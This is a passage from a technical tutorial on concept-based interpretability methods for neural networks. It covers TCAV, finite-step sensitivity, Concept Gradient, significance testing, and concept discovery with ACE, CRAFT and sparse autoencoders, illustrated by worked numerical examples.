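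Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, measure this change directly. Their method, robust concept activation vectors, adds αv to the activations, runs the rest of the network, and subtracts the original predicted probability from the new one. For a whole class, they subtract 0.5 from the share of inputs whose predicted probability doesn't fall, so zero means no consistent effect.

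The user has to choose the step size, α. Pfau and colleagues recommend one that changes the probabilities by 0.001 to 0.1. If the step is too large, the activations may no longer resemble those of any real image, and the network's response to them may be meaningless.

One test used images of lymph-node tissue. In the training images, contrast was increased only for cancerous tissue, so the network could use contrast as a shortcut. The contrast of each test image was then changed by 3% to measure how far the prediction moved. Given two images, the finite step correctly identified the one more sensitive to contrast 92% of the time, while ordinary sensitivity was right 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means unrelated rankings, agreement with the measured effects was 0.85 for the finite step and −0.09 for ordinary sensitivity. The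 advantage was smaller for textures on pictures of clothing, where the finite step was right 64% of the time and ordinary sensitivity 53%.

Those tissue results come from an early layer. In later layers, ordinary sensitivity ordered more of the pairs correctly, 68 to 70%, but the finite step was still more accurate, at 83 to 91%.

Pfau and colleagues attribute the difference to curvature in the later layers, which a derivative doesn't capture, but their own results for other step sizes make this doubtful. As the step grew from 0.1 to 1 to 10, the average change in probability grew tenfold each time, as it would if the network's response were linear. Even a step of 0.1 ordered 81% of the pairs correctly. The two scores more likely differ because they measure different things. The finite step gives a change in probability, whereas Pfau and colleagues describe the TCAV score they compared it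 with as a cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on the gradient's length. An analyst who wants to rank images by sensitivity should therefore keep that length and consider using probabilities.

Finite steps also work for language models. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, test whether a model's decisions depend on gender or race. They remove explicit mentions of the attribute from the prompt and remove the activations' component along the attribute's vector. They then add the vector multiplied by each of 11 values from −1 to 1 and record the output each time. The sensitivity is the slope of a straight line fitted to the results.

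In one task, Llama-3.1-8B judged whether loan applicants were bad credit risks. Changing the gender stated in the prompt shifted the result by less than 1%, but the slope along the gender vector corresponded to a 5% higher score for men. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, moving towards "black" along a race vector raised the conviction rate. The slope was about 20% for a vector derived from texts in two American dialects, and less than 5% for one derived from texts about people's racial identity. The two vectors came from different layers and had different scales, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

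### Concepts without a fixed direction

A larger step doesn't help if the concept's direction changes from one input to another. *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) replaces the concept vector with a function g, which can be nonlinear, that predicts how much of the concept is present. The gradient of g gives the concept's direction at each input.

With a single activation, the calculation is ordinary calculus. If the logit rises by 6 per unit of activation and the concept by 2, the logit rises by 3 per unit of the concept. With many activations, countless changes would raise the concept by one unit, so Bai and colleagues choose the smallest, which is ∇g/‖∇g‖². Its effect on the logit is

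Concept Gradient = (∇g · ∇h) / ‖∇g‖²

For example, suppose the amount of striping, g, were a₁ × a₂. The gradient of g is (a₂, a₁), which is (3, 4) for image A. Its squared length is 25, so the smallest change that raises the striping by one unit is about (0.12, 0.16). The gradient of A's zebra logit is (1, 1), which gives a Concept Gradient of 0.12 + 0.16 = 0.28. For B, the gradient of g is (0, 2), so the smallest change that adds stripes points in a different direction.

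If the concept is linear, g(a) = w·a + b, its gradient is w everywhere. The Concept Gradient is then ordinary concept sensitivity divided by ‖w‖, so the two have the same sign. Dividing by ‖w‖ can change how concepts rank. In an example from Bai and colleagues, one concept has a tenth of the effect of another, but the layer stores it at a hundredth of its original size. Its ordinary sensitivity is 10 and the other concept's is 1, which puts them in the wrong order, while their Concept Gradients are 0.1 and 1. In a real bird classifier, however, different ways of scaling gave almost identical rankings.

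To obtain g, Bai and colleagues copy the network and retrain its last layer to predict the concept. They then retrain more layers, working backwards, until the predictions stop improving. This takes more labels and computing time than finding a vector.

In a small test with known true effects, the mean squared error was 0.004 for the Concept Gradient and at least 0.035 for ordinary vectors. The main test used 112 attributes of birds, such as the shape of the bill. Each method ranked the attributes by importance for each photograph. With one common image classifier, the Concept Gradient's top 30 included 98% of the birds' actual attributes, and TCAV's included 73%.

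The bird test is weaker evidence than the small one because a method can score well by listing the attributes a bird has, whether or not the network uses them. A function trained to predict those attributes therefore has an advantage.

Another difficulty is that a concept's sensitivity also absorbs the effects of concepts correlated with it, as *ICON decomposition* (2026) points out. One remedy is to calculate all the Concept Gradients jointly, so that each describes a change in one concept while the others stay fixed, but this can give strange results. Suppose the logit is x₀ + x₁, one concept is x₀ and another is x₀ + 0.1x₁. Their Concept Gradients are both about 1 when calculated separately but −9 and 10 when calculated jointly, because raising x₀ while keeping the second concept fixed requires lowering x₁ by ten times as much. On the bird photographs, the joint calculation found only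 31% of the attributes. If two concepts nearly always occur together, it is probably better to treat them as one or to find images that separate them.

### Correcting one mistake

When a network misclassifies an image, an analyst may want to know which concepts would have to change for the network to classify it correctly. In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) search for a small set of such changes.

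The method starts with a bank of concept vectors, 168 in the main experiments. It scales each vector so that one unit is the largest amount of the concept in its example images. It then adds a weighted sum of the vectors to the image's activations and adjusts the weights, one per concept, step by step to make the correct class more probable. A penalty on the total size of the weights pushes most of them to zero. The method cannot add a concept the image already shows, remove one the image lacks, or exceed the amounts in the examples.

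Suppose the network mislabels image B as "horse" because the horse logit is 9 and the zebra logit is only 8. If stripes don't affect the horse logit, adding 0.43 units along the "striped" vector brings the zebra logit just above 9. That addition is about 15% of the largest amount of striping in the six-image example, so "too few stripes" is a plausible explanation of the mistake. If B had been on the striped side of the boundary, the method would have had to find another concept to explain the mistake.

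To test this, Abid and colleagues trained 20 networks to recognise five animals, each with a planted shortcut. In one network's training data, every image of a dog also contained snow. They then explained each network's mistakes on images without the shortcut, such as dogs on grass. Their explanations ranked the shortcut among the top three concepts for 95% of the mistakes. Ordinary concept sensitivity did so for 0.3%, which is worse than the 2% expected from choosing concepts at random.

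A simpler version, which adds the maximum amount of one concept at a time and measures the change in probability, found the shortcut for 91% of the mistakes, so most of the improvement doesn't come from searching over many concepts at once. Curvature inside the network is also unlikely to explain it, because Abid and colleagues used the last layer before the output, and only a linear calculation follows that layer. Using a realistic amount of each concept probably helped more, as did measuring the probability of the correct class, which also depends on the other classes' logits.

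The full method is useful mainly because its limits rule out implausible answers. In another experiment, the training images of dogs showed either water or a bed. For a misclassified image of a dog already in water, the simpler version still suggested adding water, while the full method ranked that change much lower.

Abid and colleagues also explained the mistakes of a network that recognises 114 skin conditions. For allergic contact dermatitis, the training data contained 259 images of the lightest skin tones but only 24 of dark skin. The network misclassified 24 test images of the condition on dark skin, and for 23 of them, "dark skin" was among the three concepts whose removal would most help to correct the prediction. A conceptual counterfactual shows what would change the network's prediction, which may differ from what people should change. In this case, the remedy is to collect more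 training images of dark skin.

### Which measure to use

The choice depends mainly on whether the question is about adding more of the concept or about the amount already present.

| Question | Measure | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Does this input show the concept? | Concept similarity | The network may not use the concept |
| Would slightly more of the concept raise the logit? | Concept sensitivity | The effect may reverse after a short distance |
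| Is the effect in the same direction across a class? | TCAV score | It doesn't depend on the size of the effect |
| How strong is the effect on average? | Mean sensitivity | A few inputs may dominate it |
| How much has the concept already contributed? | Integrated conceptual sensitivity | The result depends on the baseline |
| What would a noticeable increase do? | Finite step | Large steps may produce unrealistic activations |
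| What if the concept's direction varies between inputs? | Concept Gradient | It requires training a model of the concept |
| Which changes would correct this mistake? | Conceptual counterfactual | It can only use concepts in the bank |

For a first analysis, it is usually enough to plot the sensitivities for the whole class and measure how the output changes after a finite step for the same images. If the sensitivity and the change in output have different signs for many images, as for D, the TCAV score depends too much on the step size to report on its own.

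## Testing whether a score is more than chance

The TCAV score of 0.75 in the running example depends on three striped images and three random ones, and other images might have given a different score. Since even random images produce a concept vector, we need to know what scores can arise by chance alone.

### The original test

Kim and colleagues recommend computing the vector many times, typically 500, with fresh random negatives each time. A meaningful concept should give consistent scores. To check this, they test whether the mean score differs from 0.5, using the statistic

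t = (mean score − 0.5) / (standard deviation / √number of runs)

The further t is from zero, the smaller the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the true mean were 0.5. The test is two-sided, so scores well below 0.5 also count as significant.

They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests. They divide by two, which would turn a threshold of 0.05 into 0.025. Many analyses need a stricter correction. Testing 20 concepts at five layers takes 100 tests, about five of which would pass at 0.05 by chance. The corrected threshold is 0.05 divided by 100, or 0.0005.

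Even with that correction, a concept with a negligible effect can pass the test. Suppose 500 runs give a mean score of 0.52, barely above the neutral value of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Then t = 0.02 / (0.10/√500), or about 4.5, and the p-value is about 0.00001. With 30 runs and the same mean and standard deviation, t would be only 1.1 and the concept would fail. The result therefore depends partly on how many runs the analyst does.

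### Why repeated runs are not independent evidence

The t-test treats the 500 scores as independent observations. The random images change between runs, but the positive examples usually stay the same, so any peculiarity of those examples affects every score.

This can mislead. Suppose we treat three random images as examples of a concept, and their activations happen to average (2, 2), while random images in general average (1, 2). If each run uses many random negatives, the difference of means is always close to (1, 0). The sensitivity along (1, 0) is positive for zebra photographs A, B and D and negative for C, so nearly every run gives a TCAV score of 0.75. This meaningless concept would easily pass the t-test, with the same score as "striped".

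A formula from Schnoor and colleagues shows how much of the uncertainty comes from each set. For the difference of means, the variance of each entry of the vector is

(variance among positives / number of positives) + (variance among negatives / number of negatives)

If there are 50 positive and 50 random images and the two variances are equal, each set contributes half of the total variance. Adding random images can remove only the half that comes from the random set. Rerunning the analysis with the same 50 positives doesn't reveal the half that comes from the positives.

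Analysts can estimate the missing part by also resampling the positives. In the running example, leaving out the striped image at (4, 2) changes the striped average to (4, 0.5) and the difference of means from (3, −1) to (3, −1.5). This makes D's sensitivity negative, which lowers the TCAV score from 0.75 to 0.5. Leaving out either of the other striped images doesn't change the score.

### Random concepts as a baseline

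A better baseline is the scores of vectors that represent no concept. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) describes repeatedly computing a vector from two sets of random images, then using a t-test to compare these vectors' scores with the concept's scores. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) use 30 vectors per concept, all with the same positive examples but different negative ones, and compute the random vectors from pairs of random sets. They compare the means with Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, and require a p-value below 0.01.

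Nicolson and colleagues call the mean of the random scores the null, and find that it is often very close to 0.5. This is because swapping the two random sets reverses the vector, which turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3, so the scores should average 0.5 over many pairs. But the mean of a limited number of pairs may differ from 0.5, and inputs with a sensitivity of exactly zero lower it because they never count as positive. Thirty random sets form 435 pairs, but each set appears in 29 of them, so their scores provide much less information than 435 independent scores would.

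But comparing two means doesn't solve the problem of the shared positives. The meaningless concept above would still pass, because its scores average 0.75 and those of random vectors average about 0.5. We need to compare the concept's score with the whole spread of random scores, which can be wide. For example, a single vector in the last layer before the output can only score 0 or 1, so a score of 1 there is unremarkable.

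Pfau and colleagues use a permutation test. They shuffle the labels of the concept examples, compute a vector from the shuffled labels, and repeat this up to 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled vectors whose scores are at least as far from neutral as the real vector's score.

The running example is small enough to try every relabelling. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six images to call "striped". In 16 of them, including the correct one, the TCAV score is at least 0.25 away from 0.5, so the p-value is 16/20, or 0.8. A score of 0.75 from these six images is therefore no evidence that stripes matter to the class.

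To compare the tests, Pfau and colleagues chose two classes that seemed unrelated to the concepts, great white sharks for textures and aprons for colours. With the original TCAV procedure, they found a significant effect in every case, even after correcting for multiple tests. With their own method, which combines the finite step with the permutation test, they found a significant effect in 13% of cases for sharks and 5% for aprons before correction, and in none after it.

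Both changes helped. For sharks, before correction, switching from the t-test to the permutation test reduced the rate of significant results from 93% to 13% for the finite step, but only from 100% to 60% for the TCAV score. A baseline of random directions, drawn without using any images, gave rates of 40% for the finite step and 80% for the TCAV score, so the baseline that used real activations worked best. Some of the significant results may be real effects, because nobody knows whether the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks.

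The number of permutations limits how strict the test can be. With 500 permutations, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.002, which is also the corrected threshold for 25 tests at a significance level of 0.05. Testing more layers or concepts therefore takes more permutations.

A different kind of baseline randomises the network's weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study that scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond, because they did not correct for the number of tests. The paper's equivalent is a language model with random weights, run on 300 sentences from film reviews, where a probe could still predict, to some extent, whether a review was positive. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't help when a result is well above chance but no better than the same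 network would give with random weights.

To apply this to TCAV, we can repeat the analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. If the copy gives similar scores, the original scores are not evidence of anything the network learned. A difference in scores is less conclusive because, as Pfau and colleagues point out, concept vectors are often less accurate in untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests resetting only one block of layers or using a partly trained version, which would help narrow down where in the network and when in training an effect arises.

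### What more random examples can fix

Suppose a new set of three random images averages (1, 2.5) instead of (1, 2). The difference of means becomes (3, −1.5), as it did when we left out a striped image. D's sensitivity changes only from 0.06 to −0.09, but the TCAV score drops from 0.75 to 0.50.

In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau measure this variation by adding up the variances of the concept vector's entries. They prove that the total falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. For the difference of means, this is because the average of N independent images has 1/N of the variance of a single image. The proofs also cover logistic regression, support vector machines and concept activation regions, under some further conditions. The variance of the sensitivity falls at the same rate.

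The TCAV score is different because it depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. If D's true sensitivity were exactly zero, its estimate would be positive in about half of all runs, however many random images each run used. The score would switch between 0.75 and 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.125. If the true sensitivity were slightly above zero, the estimate would almost always have the right sign once its standard deviation was well below the true sensitivity. A class with many inputs whose sensitivities are near zero can therefore have an unstable score even when the vector is stable.

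Wenkmann and Garreau tested this on four kinds of data:

- **Images:** ResNet-50 and other image classifiers, with textures such as "striped" as the concepts.
- **Tables:** a small network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, with "male" and "female" as the concepts.
- **Text:** a classifier of film reviews and a small language model, with groups of positive, negative and neutral adjectives.
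- **Images with text:** CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes both images and text as input. For CLIP, the output was the similarity between a zebra photograph and the phrase "a photo of a zebra".

They varied N from 10 to 300, computed 50 vectors at each value and repeated the procedure ten times. The variance of the vectors fell roughly as 1/N for all four kinds of data, but the variance of the TCAV score often levelled off.

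How much the variation in TCAV scores levelled off depended on the method as well as the data. At one layer of the film-review classifier, curves fitted to the results give the score a standard deviation of about 0.15 at N = 300 with logistic regression, and more random examples would hardly reduce it. With the difference of means, the standard deviation is about 0.04 and still falling. Borderline inputs may not fully explain the levelling off, because the fitted variance of the logistic-regression vectors also levelled off, at almost a fifth of its value at N = 10.

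Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of means with as many random examples as possible when the vector itself must be stable, for example to change a model's behaviour. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend splitting the random examples into several separate sets and averaging the scores computed from each. With 2,000 random images, ten sets of 200 would be better than one set of 2,000. If the scores are independent and equally variable, the variance of their average is inversely proportional to the number of sets. Other papers call this averaged score Multi-TCAV.

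Their main analysis keeps the positive examples fixed. When they varied the number of positives instead, larger sets also gave more stable vectors and sensitivities. They point out that this doesn't guarantee quality, since even a large set may represent the wrong concept.

### Replacing votes with probabilities

Schnoor and colleagues' α-TCAV changes the score by replacing each input's yes-or-no value with Φ(αS), where S is the input's sensitivity and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The result is close to 1 for large positive sensitivities, close to 0 for large negative ones, and 0.5 at zero. α sets how steeply the result rises with S.

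The table shows both kinds of vote with α = 1, before and after we replace the random images.

| Image | Sensitivity | Yes-or-no vote | Smooth vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.63 → 0.45 | 1 → 1 | 0.74 → 0.67 |
| B | 2.53 → 2.24 | 1 → 1 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| C | −1.26 → −1.34 | 0 → 0 | 0.10 → 0.09 |
| D | 0.06 → −0.09 | 1 → 0 | 0.53 → 0.46 |
| Class score | | 0.75 → 0.50 | 0.59 → 0.55 |

D's yes-or-no vote changes completely, but its smooth vote changes by only 0.07. However, α = 1 is arbitrary. If the network's logits were all twice as large, the sensitivities would double and the smooth votes would change, although the network would rank the classes the same way.

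To avoid this, Schnoor and colleagues scale each sensitivity by its uncertainty. Let τ be the standard deviation of an input's sensitivity across repeated draws of the examples. They propose two values of α:

- α† = 1/τ makes the smooth vote the probability that the input's true sensitivity is positive, assuming that all values were equally plausible beforehand.
- α* = 1/(τ√(s − 1)) gives the same score, on average, as Multi-TCAV with s runs, but needs only one vector.

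τ is easy to estimate with the difference of means. For image D, we take the dot product of its gradient, (0.4, 1), with the activations of each example. This gives 2.2, 3.6 and 2.0 for the striped images and 1.4, 2.0 and 3.8 for the original random ones. The averages are 2.6 and 2.4, and their difference, 0.2, is D's sensitivity along the unscaled vector (3, −1). The variances are 0.76 and 1.56, so τ = √(0.76/3 + 1.56/3), or about 0.88. The ratio S/τ is 0.23, which is also Welch's t-statistic for these two groups.

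With α†, D's vote is Φ(0.23), or 0.59, which means the probability that its true sensitivity is positive is only 59%. The votes for A, B and C are 0.96, 0.999 and 0.0003, and the class score is 0.64. With α* and three runs, the class score would be 0.61. Three images per group are far too few to estimate a variance reliably, but the calculation is the same for larger sets.

A score based on α† still doesn't measure the size of an effect. As the number of examples grows, τ shrinks and the votes approach 0 or 1, even for tiny sensitivities. A class score near 1 may therefore mean only that the analyst used enough images to be sure of the sign.

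### Split the examples or pool them?

For a fixed number of random examples, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting them over several runs, while Schnoor and colleagues recommend using them all for a single vector with smooth votes. They disagree partly because Wenkmann and Garreau don't consider smooth votes. Both groups agree that averaging several runs makes the ordinary TCAV score more stable.

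Splitting the examples into sets makes each vector noisier, because it is computed from fewer examples. Suppose an input's true sensitivity equals the standard deviation of its estimate when we use all the examples. If the estimates are normally distributed, a single vector gives a positive estimate 84% of the time. If we split the examples into ten sets, the standard deviation of each estimate is about 3.2 times larger, and only 62% of the estimates are positive. Averaging over the ten sets reduces the standard deviation of the fraction of positive estimates from 0.37 to 0.15, but biases the fraction towards 0.5. The rule that variance is inversely proportional to the number of runs doesn't account for the noise added by splitting. It is most accurate when the TCAV score's variance has already levelled off, so that using smaller sets hardly increases it.

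With α*, the smooth vote has the same average of 0.62 and a variance that is no larger. For an input whose true sensitivity is zero, the variance is about a third lower. This result assumes that each input's sensitivity is normally distributed across repeated draws and that we know how the vector varies. Normality is a reasonable assumption for the difference of means with many examples, since averages tend towards a normal distribution. But we never know exactly how the vector varies, and with an estimated τ the guarantee may fail.

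Schnoor and colleagues tested the methods on ten attributes and ten species of birds, with 40, 160 or 400 examples. They drew 250 sets of examples for each combination and used five runs for Multi-TCAV. As predicted, α* gave almost the same average scores as Multi-TCAV but with less variance, and the ordinary TCAV score varied most. The concept rankings hardly changed between methods, so the choice of method affects the scores more than the order of clearly separated concepts.

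Pooling therefore seems the better default with the difference of means, since τ then takes little extra work. Splitting is still useful when the software reports only the ordinary TCAV score, or when the classifier's variability is hard to estimate. Neither approach can correct systematic errors, such as those that arise when all the positive examples share the same background.

### What to report

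A reader needs enough information to judge whether a score could be due to chance and whether the effect is large enough to matter. A report should state:

- the layer, the method used to find the vector, and the numbers of positives, negatives and class inputs
- the number of runs, and whether they used the same positives
- the mean score and its spread across runs, along with the spread when the positives are resampled
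- the range of scores from random or relabelled examples at the same layer, and the share at least as far from 0.5 as the concept's score
- how many concepts, classes and layers the analyst tested, including those without a significant result, and the correction used
- the mean sensitivity or the effect of a finite step
- for smooth votes, the choice of α and the method used to estimate τ

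## Letting the network propose the concepts

A significance test can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to test. If a network recognises basketball games by the players' jerseys and the analyst only tries "ball" and "hoop", both may pass, but the explanation will leave out the jerseys. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, point out that the number of possible concepts is unlimited and that people may not choose the right ones. Discovery methods instead search the activations for groups or directions that recur across many inputs, and a person or another model names these afterwards.

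### Clustering pieces of images

Ghorbani and colleagues' method, ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), finds concepts for one class at a time.

1. Collect images of the class. Fifty were enough in their experiments.
2. Cut each image into 15, 50 and 80 segments in three separate passes. Large segments tend to contain whole objects, and small ones contain parts or textures. Fifty images give 7,250 segments.
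3. Resize each segment to the network's input size and record its activations at one layer.
4. Group the segments with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. Each cluster is a candidate concept.
5. Remove segments that lie far from their cluster's centre, and clusters that come from a single image.
6. Use each remaining cluster as the positive examples for a concept vector, and rank the clusters by TCAV score.

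Schmalwasser and colleagues found that FastCAV can replace the support vector machine in the last step.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes of a common image classifier. For "police van", the tyres and the police logo were important but the asphalt was not. For "basketball", the players' jerseys were the most important concept, ahead of the ball. The researchers then found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked for that class. However, the ball ranked first when Schrouff and colleagues used integrated sensitivity, so it is safer to conclude that jerseys matter than that they matter most.

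In another test, Ghorbani and colleagues pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network gave the right label more than 80% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. For these classes, the network seems able to classify an image from its parts without their usual arrangement.

ACE has weaknesses, several of which Fel and colleagues list in the paper on their own method, CRAFT. Each segment can belong to only one cluster, so a patch of striped fur seen through grass counts as either stripes or grass. ACE also removes outliers, which may discard useful information. It fills the space around a segment with a plain colour, which can affect the activations.

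### Writing activations as sums of concepts

CRAFT addresses the first problem by letting each piece of an image contain several concepts in different amounts. It uses random rectangular crops instead of segments, since modern networks are often trained on such crops. The crops come from images that the network assigned to the class, including misclassified ones, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the labels.

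The activations of all the crops form a table, A, with one row per crop and one column per activation. CRAFT approximates this table by non-negative matrix factorisation:

minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², with every entry of U and W at least 0

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains. The analyst chooses the number of concepts.

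For example, suppose a layer has two activations and the method has found the directions (3, 1), which we call "stripes", and (1, 2), which we call "grass". A crop with activations (7, 4) is exactly 2 × (3, 1) + 1 × (1, 2), or two units of stripes and one of grass. If k-means had placed its centres at the same two points, it would have assigned the crop to "stripes" alone, with a squared error of 25.

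The amounts can't be negative, so concepts can add up but never cancel. Without this rule, a crop might be described as "a lot of stripes minus some sky", which is hard to interpret. The activations must also be non-negative, which is true of many layers but not all.

For the class "chain saw", CRAFT found the engine and the blade, but also heads, vegetation, tree trunks and jeans, a concept an analyst might not have thought to test.

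Some of the directions still mix several things, because late layers tend to merge everything that belongs to a class. CRAFT can split such a concept by taking the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorising their activations at an earlier layer. To test this, Fel and colleagues showed people five crops and asked which one came from a different concept of the same class. Machine learning experts were right 70% of the time for the original concepts and 75% for the sub-concepts, a difference that could be due to chance. Non-experts improved from 61% to 67%.

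In two of three tests, people predicted a network's answers on new images more accurately with CRAFT's explanations than with none. For a network that tells huskies from wolves, they were 1.53 times as accurate, compared with 1.34 for the best saliency method and 1.15 for ACE. CRAFT's advantage was much smaller for a network that classifies leaves (1.15, against 1.05 for ACE). For two similar species of fox, people did worse with CRAFT or ACE than with no explanation.

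### Large dictionaries with few active directions

A factorisation usually describes one class with a small number of directions. A sparse autoencoder can learn thousands of directions from a whole dataset, with the restriction that only a few are active for any one input. It has two parts. The encoder turns the activations, a, into a long list of non-negative amounts, z, and the decoder rebuilds the activations as Dz, where each column of D is one direction. A common version, called TopK, trains both parts to

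minimise the average of ‖a − Dz‖², with at most K non-zero entries in z

An older version uses a penalty instead of a fixed limit. The penalty is λ times the sum of the entries of z, so every active direction increases it.

With K = 1, the best description of the crop at (7, 4) is 2.5 units of "stripes", or (7.5, 2.5), which leaves a squared error of 2.5. With K = 2, the description is exact. A small K makes the explanation shorter but loses more of the activations.

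*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) shows that clustering and factorisation are both forms of dictionary learning. Both approximate the activations by combining a few learned directions, and they differ only in which combinations they allow. K-means allows one direction per input, with a fixed weight. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) extends this view to concept bottleneck models. These also combine concepts with non-negative weights, but they learn the concepts from labels.

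*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on DINOv2, a large vision transformer, using 2,000 directions for each method. The TopK autoencoder accounted for 90% of the variation in the activations, while two variants of non-negative factorisation accounted for 67% and 55%.

The autoencoder's directions were much less reproducible, however. The researchers trained each method several times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. They then matched the directions from two runs as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.54 for the TopK autoencoder and about 0.93 for the two factorisations. They take a value near 0.5 to mean that roughly half the concepts reappear in another run, but the average would be the same if every concept had shifted by about 57 degrees. In either case, a concept that appears in only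 one run is weak evidence about the network.

They solve this by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, plus a small correction. This raised the stability to 0.93 and barely changed reconstruction accuracy. Among 16,000 directions in DINOv2, they found one for the shadows of dogs and another that responds to barbers but not to their customers.

Even a good reconstruction leaves out some of the information the network uses to classify images, so that information is also missing from the explanation. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) replaced DINOv2's activations with each method's reconstruction and measured the network's classification accuracy. It fell from 84.3% to 82.2% with a TopK autoencoder and to 78.3% with a factorisation.

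Their own method, DUNE, avoids this loss by splitting the network's existing units. For each unit, DUNE takes the image patches that activate it most and records how much each unit in the previous layer contributed. If a unit responds to both dogs and violins, the two usually reach it through different connections, so their contributions form separate clusters. DUNE divides the unit's incoming weights among new subunits, one per cluster, so that the subunits always add up to the original unit and the network's output stays the same.

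The subunits were also more coherent than the directions from the other methods, and their stability across runs was 0.92. But DUNE treats each unit separately, so it may find the same concept many times. Its subunits are also active for most inputs and can be negative, so an explanation of one prediction can't just list the few that are active.

### Tracing one prediction through chosen units

Concept Relevance Propagation, by Achtibat and colleagues, identifies which internal units contributed to a single prediction, whereas the methods above find concepts in a whole collection of inputs. It treats each channel of a layer as a possible concept, so it needs no extra training.

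Concept Relevance Propagation builds on an older method that starts with the logit and divides it among the units of the layer below. In the simplest version, each unit's share, called its relevance, is proportional to its contribution. Each unit then passes its relevance down in the same way until it reaches the pixels. The result is an ordinary heatmap in which all the concepts overlap. To separate them, Concept Relevance Propagation sets the relevance of all but the chosen channels to zero at one layer, then continues down to the pixels.

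For example, suppose a "dog" logit of 10 receives 6 from a channel that responds to fur, 3 from one that responds to eyes and 1 from the rest. To map the fur, we keep only the 6. If two thirds of the fur channel's activation came from the dog's back and one third from its head, the back receives 4 and the head 2. The map shows which regions activated the fur channel, and its values sum to 6, the channel's contribution to the logit.

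The analyst still has to work out what the channel represents. Example images that activate it strongly can mislead, because a strong activation may have little influence on the output. Achtibat and colleagues therefore choose the examples in which the channel has the most relevance for a given class. In a photograph of a northern flicker, a type of woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap highlighted the head. Their method also found channels for dots on the body and stripes on the wings, and the dots contributed most to the prediction.

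Selected units at several layers can show how a network builds up a concept. In one network, a channel for "animal on branch" drew on lower-layer channels for horizontal pieces of wood and for colourful feathers. But the explanations are harder to interpret when units and concepts don't match one to one. If a channel responds to both dogs and violins, its map and examples will mix the two, and a concept spread over many channels will be divided among their explanations. Splitting the units first, as DUNE does, might help with the mixed channels.

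### Ranking the concepts

A discovery method may return many concepts that the prediction hardly depends on, so we need to rank them. ACE uses TCAV scores, which ignore the size of an effect. CRAFT uses a measure called the total Sobol index. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, records the output, Y, and repeats this many times. The index for concept i is

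Sᵢ = (average variance of Y when only concept i varies) / (total variance of Y)

Suppose the logit is a₁ − a₂. For the crop with two units of stripes and one of grass, the stripes contribute 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 and the grass contributes 1 × (1 − 2) = −1, for a total logit of 3. With random multipliers M₁ and M₂, the logit is 4M₁ − M₂. Multiplying a variable by a constant multiplies its variance by the constant squared, so the indices are 16/17 and 1/17, or 0.94 and 0.06. The index doesn't show that the grass lowers the logit, so the signed contributions are worth reporting too.

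Fel and colleagues removed concepts from the activations in order of importance, ranked by either the Sobol index or TCAV. The logit fell faster with the Sobol ranking, so the Sobol index was better at finding the concepts that mattered.

Signed contributions are simplest when only a linear calculation follows the layer. Kůr and colleagues prove that three common methods then give the same contributions. These methods are removing a concept, adding it alone, and multiplying its amount by the gradient. The sum of the contributions and a constant equals the logit of the reconstructed activations. They also prove a limit on how much this logit can differ from the original. If the logit can change by at most 2 per unit of distance between activations and the typical reconstruction error is 0.5, the typical difference is at most 1.

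### Completeness and ConceptSHAP

Every concept on a list may matter to the prediction while the most important one is missing. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore measure how much of the network's accuracy the concepts can recover together:

completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (network's accuracy − chance)

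To find the accuracy from concept scores, the method computes the dot product of the activations for each part of the input with each concept vector and sets low values to zero. A small network learns to turn these scores back into activations, which then pass through the original later layers. If the original network's accuracy is 0.80, chance accuracy is 0.10 and the accuracy from concept scores is 0.66, completeness is (0.66 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.80.

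In their 2022 review, Yeh and colleagues suggest also using the completeness measure for concepts that people choose. If completeness is low, the analyst should look for more concepts.

Concepts can be important even if their completeness is low. Suppose a network answers "yes" when an odd number of ten concepts are present, and each is independently present half the time. Someone who knows whether each of nine concepts is present can still only guess the answer, so those nine have a completeness of 0, although the answer depends on every one of them.

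High completeness doesn't mean the concepts are meaningful. In a layer with 512 activations, 512 random directions would preserve nearly all the information. Completeness is therefore more informative for a small set of concepts, especially when compared with the score of the same number of random directions. Completeness also measures accuracy on the true labels, so a set of concepts could score 1 even if it led to correct predictions on different images than the network's.

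ConceptSHAP divides completeness among the concepts. It averages how much completeness rises when we add a concept, over every order in which we could add them all. For a set of m concepts, the share of concept i is

sᵢ = Σ [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] × [η(S with i) − η(S)]

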